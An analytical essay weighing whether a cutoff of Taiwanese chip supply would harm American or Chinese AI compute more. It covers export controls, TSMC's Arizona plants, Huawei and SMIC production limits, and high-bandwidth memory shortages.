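# Would a Taiwan Chip Cutoff Hurt China's or America's AI Effort More?

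## Where American and Chinese AI chips come from

Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the advanced AI chips that American companies use to train and run their models. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A cutoff, meaning a stop in deliveries of chips made in Taiwan, would affect both the American and Chinese AI industries. Analysts disagree about which would lose more and whether America's lead in compute (the computing power available for AI) would shrink or grow.

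The United States depends on Taiwan more than China does, but it could lose more chips in a cutoff and still come out further ahead. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes the island's hardware suppliers as indispensable to the growth of the American AI industry. China depends on them less because American export controls have pushed it toward weaker chips from its own factories. But those factories make few AI chips, and the United States already has several times as much compute as China to fall back on.

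The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers all kinds of chips across every industry, so it is a poor guide to AI alone.

### From design to data center

An AI chip begins as a design. A foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Engineers call each generation of this process a node and label it in nanometers, with smaller numbers meaning denser transistors. The processor needs data very quickly, so a memory company stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two into one working chip. A server maker then mounts the chips in racks with power, cooling and networking, and ships them to a data center.

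| Step | Nvidia chip | Huawei Ascend chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Huawei, China |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC, **Taiwan** | SMIC, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korean companies | Foreign memory, with Chinese substitutes arriving |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, **Taiwan** | Chinese companies |
| Server assembly | Largely Taiwanese companies, in **Taiwan** and abroad | Huawei and Chinese contractors |

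For the leading American chips, Epoch AI tracks wafers from TSMC's 3nm and 5nm generations and a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC has begun making some of the wafers in Arizona, but its business is still centered in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. American companies that buy from Nvidia's competitors still depend on the island. AMD's Helios system relies on the Taiwanese packaging firms Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware, and on the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. OpenAI also chose TSMC for its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom.

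Huawei, by contrast, now relies on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, for its Ascend AI chips, though some earlier Ascends contain dies from TSMC. Its foreign weak point is memory, which comes mainly from South Korea.

Besides Ascends, China's AI companies use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rent in foreign data centers. These chips come from Taiwan, as do the Nvidia chips used in the United States. Until recently, some Chinese designers also had their own chips made at TSMC. China therefore depends on Taiwan in several ways, mostly through intermediaries.

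### Measuring the gap

AI chips vary too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the processors it makes with Google, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

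A cutoff would reduce the compute a country adds each year, but the compute it has already installed would keep running. The world's installed compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that steady rate, the latest twelve months account for 60% of all compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). Losing a year of new compute would therefore be a much bigger loss than losing a year of sales in a mature industry, where one year's sales add only a little to what customers already own.

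The compute gap is American compute divided by Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which puts the gap at about 7 to 1. The ratio and the absolute difference can move in opposite directions. For example, if American compute grew from 72 units to 82 and Chinese compute grew from 10 to 15, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to 5.5 while the difference rose from 62 units to 67.

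The shares come from customs records. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Almost every chip bound for an American or Chinese data center therefore has to cross a border, where customs offices record it and its destination. Epoch AI adds an estimate of China's domestic production, which crosses no border. The same news report puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, so the trend has favored the United States. It also puts China's share at 18% by number of chips. Since China has only 10% of the compute, its average AI chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

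Smuggling is the obvious problem with this method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI takes the mismatch as a sign of chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's, so almost all of the uncertainty is on the Chinese side of the ratio.

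Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in places like Malaysia, which counts of the compute located in China leave out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the more permissive of its two policy scenarios, the ratio of American to Chinese compute peaks at 7 in 2027.

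### Three forms of cutoff

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from Taiwan, which would end chip deliveries at once but leave the factories intact. TSMC might keep making wafers for a time, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and the plants also need imported chemicals and spare parts. If the blockade ended before much had broken down, shipments could restart within months. China could also let some shipments through, including orders for its own companies, although Taiwan might refuse to fill those orders.

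If fighting or sabotage destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, nobody would get chips from them for years. A leading-edge plant takes years to build and equip even in peacetime, and many of the engineers who know how to run one live in Taiwan. The United States and China would each have to rely on the chips they already had and whatever they could make or buy elsewhere.

China might gain chips from a cutoff only if it captured Taiwan's factories. The factories would survive in that case, but they run on Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need regular servicing, which those countries' governments would presumably forbid. It is hard to say how long or how well the factories would run without it. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip factories, since that aim would conflict with China's efforts to free its AI industry from Taiwanese suppliers. This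 is a good argument about Beijing's motive, but not about what China could do with the factories once it had them.

### Export controls from 2020 to 2025

China's lower dependence on Taiwan is largely a result of US export controls. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended those controls to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei using American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei, which had been one of TSMC's most advanced customers, then had to find a foundry in China.

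On October 7, 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened the controls from particular companies to all of China. The rule added advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to the control list, and it required licenses for goods going into Chinese supercomputers or chipmaking, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

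Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips for the Chinese market. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) pointed out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that these versions kept their full compute and memory speed and lost only some of the speed of the links between chips. Their main subject was the Kirin 9000S, a phone chip Huawei had just released. SMIC made it on a 7nm process without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing technology behind the newest nodes, using older machines that China could still buy, much as TSMC had done for its own first 7nm chips. Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls were failing. They calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could yield over 10 million H100-sized processors a year, even if half were defective.

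They were right that SMIC could make the chip but far too optimistic about how soon Chinese AI chips would arrive in volume. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One reason is that Washington kept tightening export controls. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits on chips to cover the A800 and H800, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the limits on chipmaking tools. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and covered more goods made outside the United States.

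Chinese designers other than Huawei could still order from TSMC if their chips fell below the limits, and some of TSMC's output ended up in Huawei's processors. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries, starting in January 2025, to presume that an advanced processor needed a license. A later amendment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption: through a designer on the bureau's approved list, through an approved packaging company, or by showing that the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" one.

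### Sales and foundry access in late 2026

Policy on finished Nvidia chips has been much less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, which halted its sales to China. The administration reversed the decision that summer, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that official Nvidia exports paused long enough for Huawei to become China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated performance.

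In January 2026 Washington went further and made it possible to license exports to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and production for China may not divert foundry capacity from chips for the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks diversion has happened anyway. It notes that H200s need the same manufacturing capacity as Nvidia's newer chips, which are in short supply, and that Nvidia had already made 250,000 H200s for China.

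Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers, and by November the obstacle was that the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. If Beijing approved the imports, a Taiwan cutoff could not stop the chips in Hong Kong, because they have already left Taiwan.

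The American position on foundries and rented compute hardened on November 19, when a new rule took effect. Its official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only the renting of chips in other countries. The rule itself is wider, as the law firm analysis in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows:

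- Data centers abroad need a license to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.
- Exporters need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.
- Foundries have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip needs a license.

The foundry provision had the most direct effect in Taiwan. TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer had an American license, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order 28nm and 40nm chips, but only without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, which rules out a competitive AI chip. Some of these designers used TSMC's 7nm process until the day the rule took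 effect. No mainland Chinese firms are on the list of approved designers. TSMC now also checks parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, so ordering through a foreign subsidiary should be harder.

Beijing may also bar Chinese companies from using foreign chipmaking services. *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry was weighing such a ban. It would cover companies including Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which still described it as a proposal in September. The plan seems to be public only through press reports, with no official text. A ban would keep Chinese designers away from TSMC even if Washington loosened its own restrictions, and the H20 and H200 suggest that Washington changes its policy often. Without a ban, a future American license could let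 those designers return to TSMC, and a cutoff would then stop their orders.

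## What the United States would lose

A cutoff would stop almost all the new compute that American companies plan to install. TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's processors, Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, and OpenAI's Jalapeño. It fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including phone and computer processors, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher when packaging is included, because nearly every major AI chip goes through its CoWoS packaging process.

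At the growth rate Epoch AI reports for computing power, a year without new chips would leave American companies with 60% less compute than they would otherwise have had. They would have to divide their existing machines between larger training runs and new customers.

### A foundry with no spare capacity

American companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. In 2024 and 2025 the usual obstacle was electricity for data centers, but CNAS found that chips became the obstacle in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that his company's wafer supply was the bottleneck.

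Capacity is tightest at 3nm, the node used for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7. TSMC was using about 70% of its 3nm capacity in early 2025 and 100% or more by the end of that year, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its 2nm capacity through 2028. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

TSMC cannot fix this quickly. It cut its investment in 2023 and 2024, and a new plant takes two to four years to build. Wei has also said publicly that he worries AI demand might not last. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Wei said in October 2026 that the shortfall was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would grow or shrink.

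CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, but it matters just as much for a cutoff. A factory with idle machines could use them after a blockade to make up some of the lost orders. TSMC has almost none at its most advanced nodes, so it could not make up the wafers it failed to produce. American companies would get back their old rate of supply, but months late.

AI companies could still draw on one reserve, the manufacturing capacity now used for other customers' chips. They used to grow by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's wafers. CNAS thinks this is reaching its limit on some production lines, but phone chips still take up a good deal of advanced capacity, including in Arizona.

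### The chips already installed

Compute already in data centers would be the biggest asset to survive a cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes their data centers abroad and leaves out other American owners, such as xAI, so it measures something different from the 72% of compute located in the United States. The figure is also a year old, so more than half of today's compute was probably added since then.

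Older chips hold their value surprisingly well. CNAS cites rental data showing that an hour on an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, even though Nvidia has since released much better chips. Meta has said it will keep some older data centers running longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough. A cutoff would push every company to do the same. Spare parts would eventually become scarce, since many of them also come from Taiwan, but a data center can keep running after losing a few percent of its chips.

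Inventories would help much less. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put the company's inventory at 87 days, but a foundry's inventory includes raw materials and half-finished wafers, and most of TSMC's would presumably be stuck in Taiwan. It had risen by a week mainly because TSMC was starting up its 2nm process. American buyers would still get the chips already in transit or at server factories outside Taiwan, but after a year of shortage, probably few of them have large stockpiles.

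### Could Arizona fill the gap?

As of December 5, TSMC had committed $265 billion to Arizona, but only one of its plants there was making chips (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for moving in equipment. TSMC has since brought the second plant forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027, according to a Chinese report on its October earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*).

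| Arizona plant | Process | Latest reported status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and newer | Equipment due September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2nm or newer | Site preparation | No date found |
| Fifth fab | 2nm or newer | Broke ground December 4, 2026 | No date announced |
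| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date announced |

The first plant is more useful than its single line in the table suggests. It has made wafers for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin, since October 2025. TSMC's announcements about the site don't include wafer counts, but Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026. If those chips average 50 to 100 square millimeters, which is a guess, Apple alone would use roughly 7,000 to 15,000 wafers a month.

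In an emergency, Washington could try to turn that capacity over to AI. By the method Patel and colleagues used for SMIC, 10,000 wafers a month in Arizona would yield roughly 3.5 million working H100-sized processors a year, even if half the chips made were defective. The world probably added more than 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, if its stock of AI compute kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated. So Apple's share of one Arizona plant might replace about a sixth of the world's new compute. This is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that wafers are not the main weakness of the American plants.

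The main weakness is packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that every Blackwell die from Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona had only reached early construction by December. There is no good evidence that anyone can yet finish a leading Nvidia chip in volume without sending it to Taiwan. If a cutoff happened tomorrow, the processors made in Arizona would be unusable.

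Amkor, an American packaging company, may change this first. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month later, Nvidia agreed to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion for more packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona campus in October 2025, it expected to start production in early 2028.

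Large AI chips are also difficult to package. 张 reports that TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that Wei told investors in October he thought no other company could do this yet. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rival that can package ordinary chips may still be unable to package Nvidia's largest ones.

Even a fully packaged processor is only part of a server. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei in June that the United States also needs to bring over production of circuit boards and older types of chips. According to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, Feith dismissed rumors that America could do without Taiwan within 18 months and expected the dependence to last many years. AI servers also need central processors, and TSMC says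 that nearly all the companies that design them are its customers.

### Samsung and Intel

Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC in advanced chipmaking. Samsung makes chips in South Korea and has built a plant in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla placed a $16.5 billion order in 2025. Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona and has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. A cutoff limited to Taiwan would leave these plants intact, although a wider war could disrupt shipping from South Korea.

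Neither company could start making Nvidia's chips right away. Each foundry has its own design rules, so Nvidia would have to rework a processor's layout, order new masks (the stencils used to print the chip), and test the result before production began. This normally takes a year or more. Customers must requalify their designs even when they move to a new TSMC plant, according to GeekRadar. Intel's packaging plant might help sooner, perhaps by packaging dies from TSMC's Arizona fab, but those dies were designed for TSMC's packaging and would probably need changes too.

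Capacity is the other problem. CNAS sees no viable alternative to the industry's few dominant suppliers when demand jumps. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) went further and called TSMC the only company making chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI needs. They wrote that in August 2025, and a shortage this severe gives designers a strong reason to try Samsung or Intel. Any designs they move before a cutoff would help far more than those they start moving afterwards.

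Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, is a more distant possibility. TSMC is discussing whether to use some of the factory's capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate it.

### The case that America would be hurt more

Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warn that Beijing could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to win the island and level the AI race at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, likewise argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's. Sherry Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations adds that China already seems to be planning an AI industry without Taiwan's foundries. Put together, their case looks like this:

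1. America's lead in AI rests on having more compute.
2. That compute comes from Taiwan.
3. Nothing could replace Taiwan's chips in time.
4. China would lose much less, because it already gets few of them.
5. China could therefore catch up or pull ahead.

Customs records and TSMC's schedule document the dependence on Taiwan, showing where the chips go and how little of the work Arizona can do today. The evidence that nothing could replace Taiwan in time is solid for the next year or so, but beyond that the claim is a forecast. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States would gain any meaningful independence before 2030. President Trump expects the country to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but Hsiao thinks shortages of labor and water may delay the plants until it is too late for them to matter. The packaging delays make the pessimistic forecasts more likely to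 be right.

It is less clear how much of America's AI lead comes from compute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick have some good evidence that chips matter: DeepSeek's chief executive called access to them the company's biggest problem, and DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked compute. But they also write that Chinese labs were only a few months behind. If a country with a fraction of America's compute can stay that close, losing part of the compute lead might not shrink America's lead in models much. It could also shrink that lead a lot, since the effects of a compute shortage may take years to show.

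These works mostly assume the claim about China's losses. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published theirs, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which TSMC made, so a cutoff would have stopped a large legal supply. Hsiao's evidence is Beijing's proposal to keep Chinese companies away from foreign foundries. The proposal is some evidence of what Beijing wants, but it also suggests that Chinese companies were still ordering from those foundries. Chinese designers were in fact using TSMC's 7nm process until November.

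Hsiao doubts that Beijing would invade to capture the factories. This only partly conflicts with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which requires only that China want to stop the chips from reaching America. That motive would remain even if China could never run the factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do say that politics would matter more to Beijing than AI.

They also think China's opportunity is shrinking. As TSMC's foreign plants supply more of America's chips, cutting off Taiwan would do less damage, so Beijing has a reason to act early. This argument is sensible but incomplete, because TSMC is also expanding at home. According to 张, it plans to build 13 new advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere. The number of American chips that a cutoff could stop may therefore keep rising for at least a while, even as TSMC's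 Arizona production grows.

The last step of the argument, that a larger American loss would give China the lead, is the weakest. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not estimate how much compute either country has, so they cannot say how long China would take to catch up. Starting from a lead of 7 to 1, American companies could add no compute for a year while China doubled its own, and still have 3.5 times as much. China would need almost three doublings to catch up, even if American companies added nothing during that time.

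## What China would lose and what it could still make

A cutoff would not stop China from making AI chips, because Huawei now gets its processors from SMIC. But Huawei makes few of them, and they are weak. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips this year, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, can do 2 quadrillion calculations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that many AI models can use. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion, about seven times as many. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine the two gaps and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. (Four times seven is 28, but both companies sell a mix of models.)

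Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the top of Epoch's range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would still add more than 40% to China's own stock in a year. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that this stock was about 2 million at the end of 2025. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would add a little more. If Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch assumes, the national total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million.

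Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar result for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied each chip's performance, taken from the companies' published roadmaps, by an assumed number of chips. Epoch instead worked out how many chips Huawei could finish with the memory it had. McGuire's median case uses the high end of public estimates for Huawei's production, and the high case uses twice that number. In both cases, Nvidia's production grows by 50% a year.

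| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |

McGuire meant the high case to be very generous to Huawei. But Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the high case and is twice McGuire's median. Analysts can evidently be wrong about Huawei's output by a factor of two, but only a much larger error would change the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire also expects Huawei's share to fall to 1% or 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve.

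These figures probably overstate how well Huawei's chips work in practice, since they measure theoretical performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performed 60% as well as an Nvidia H100. According to Epoch, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascends, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese labs use it, but for now Ascends are better substitutes for Nvidia chips in running models than in training them.

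### Why SMIC is stuck at 7nm

Export controls stop SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and can misalign the pattern. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also attributes SMIC's difficulties to the lack of EUV machines. Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements for them until after 2030.

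SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei could make up for this with larger processors, but a smaller share of them would work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of working dies falls exponentially with their area (yield = e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area). In Epoch's example, 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, and 18% of 665-square-millimeter dies. Huawei shrank the dies in its Ascend processors from about 665 to 400 square millimeters between the 910C and the 950, probably for this reason.

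SMIC's next process, due in Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2028, should be only about 20% denser than its current one. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Huawei and SMIC were about five years behind TSMC and that Huawei promised 1.4nm chips by 2031. The 1.4nm label refers to the density of the stack, but the transistors themselves would still be 5nm to 7nm class. The first Ascend to use the technique isn't due until 2030.

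All this would hold Huawei back much less in a cutoff than it does today. SMIC would still have its factories on the mainland, while TSMC's customers would have lost their supply from Taiwan.

### The memory shortage

In 2026 Huawei has had more trouble getting memory than getting processors. Epoch estimates that its 1.5 million chips divide up as follows:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
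| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The smuggling figures are very uncertain. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

About a third of the chips need foreign memory. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, so the other 990,000 chips equal roughly 500,000 H100s. This is a reasonable estimate of what Huawei could have made this year with Chinese memory alone, and it is about 2% of Nvidia's output.

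Epoch itself gives a lower figure, estimating that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. This counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out those with slower memory, which make up half of this year's Ascends. Huawei's roadmap shows no plan to keep making such chips, but losing foreign HBM would give the company a good reason to change the roadmap, so 1% looks like a low estimate.

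Epoch expects Nvidia to ship nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so 1% of Nvidia's output would put Huawei at just under 1 million. Huawei could then make slightly more compute in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone than it makes today with all its foreign memory. Huawei's output falls as a percentage of Nvidia's because Nvidia grows faster, and Nvidia could not grow that fast without Taiwan.

China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch cites an estimate that CXMT, the largest, will increase its HBM output from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with several other Chinese companies also making HBM, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least half of what Nvidia makes now. If a war destroyed Taiwan's factories and they took years to replace, this growth would matter far more than what Huawei can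 make in 2026. But the scenario presumably requires CXMT to keep getting foreign chipmaking tools, which is doubtful in a war.

### What China still gets from Taiwan

Until recently, China depended on Taiwan to make even the AI chips it designed itself. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Epoch says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) called this TSMC's "secret pipeline" to China.

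McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority of Huawei's 910-series chips, and perhaps all of them. Epoch's production figures are consistent with this, implying that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two each, in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips and the 430,000 910Cs for 2026 would have required almost exactly three million dies, allowing for the 20% of chips that fail in packaging. The match may be a coincidence, and SMIC probably made some of the dies, but TSMC could have supplied the whole series.

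A cutoff can't take those dies back, and few of them are likely to be left. The Decoder reported in 2025 that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted the stockpile would run out within nine months. In Epoch's model, Huawei uses up the last of it in 2026. Since TSMC has also stopped taking 7nm orders from other Chinese designers, a cutoff in 2027 would do almost no direct damage to the production of Chinese-designed AI chips.

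China would lose its supply of Nvidia chips. The market research firm IDC gave Nvidia 34% of China's AI chip market in early 2026. These chips come to China in several ways, and a cutoff would affect each differently:

- **Legal imports** would stop once the chips outside Taiwan ran out. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong are worth about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, so Beijing could soften the first year of a cutoff just by letting them in.
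- **Smuggled chips**, roughly a third of China's compute, would become much harder to get. Smugglers could still buy chips that had already left Taiwan, but they would be bidding against every AI company in the world.
- **Rented chips** would keep running, since they are already in data centers abroad. But Washington could order the owners to stop serving Chinese customers. That would cost China compute it is using now, and free it for someone else.

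How much China would lose depends a good deal on American export policy. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. These sales would help Chinese AI companies a lot, but they would also make China much more dependent on Taiwan. McGuire uses the figure to argue against the sales, but someone worried mainly about an attack on Taiwan could use it to argue for them, because they would give China more to lose.

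Rhodium Group thinks Washington could either start trading chip access for other concessions or enforce its controls much harder, but considers something in between more likely. Beijing doesn't want to depend on what Washington decides. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes China's strategy as keeping access to the best American chips while building up its own chip industry. If that works, China will have a bigger supply to lose in a cutoff, but also more factories to fall back on.

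### What a wider war could stop

China's chip factories are safe from a cutoff limited to Taiwan, but they need supplies from countries that would probably side with the United States in a war, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Export controls already ban sales of HBM to China, so Huawei has relied on smuggling and on the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before the ban. Smuggling would be much harder if South Korea were at war or if its government seriously enforced an embargo.

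Chipmaking tools are a bigger problem in the long run. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts them at 70% to 80% of the cost of a new chip plant and traces their supply chain to the United States, Europe and East Asia. China can still buy many of them. Epoch finds, for example, that current controls don't cover most of the tools needed to stack chips. At Besi, a leading maker of such tools, Chinese customers accounted for roughly 27% of sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year. A wartime embargo could end those sales within days and prevent much of the growth that Epoch forecasts for Huawei and CXMT.

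Existing plants would suffer more slowly. They wear out parts and use up chemicals, and China imports some of both, including most of its advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers print patterns into. SMIC has surely built up stocks after six years of export controls, but there seems to be no public estimate of how long they would last. This is probably the largest unknown in any forecast of China's wartime chip production. China would come through a long war with a working AI chip industry if SMIC could run for three years on its stocks, but if they lasted only six months, China would end up in much the same position as the United States, with far less compute already installed.

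Huawei has prepared for this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the company has bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its own plants and some to take apart and copy. Huawei also set up a company, SiCarrier, to make the copies. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a study that found Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. That benefit is plausible for memory, where China had little HBM production of its own two years ago and now has some. It is much less plausible for lithography, the step that has kept SMIC at 7nm.

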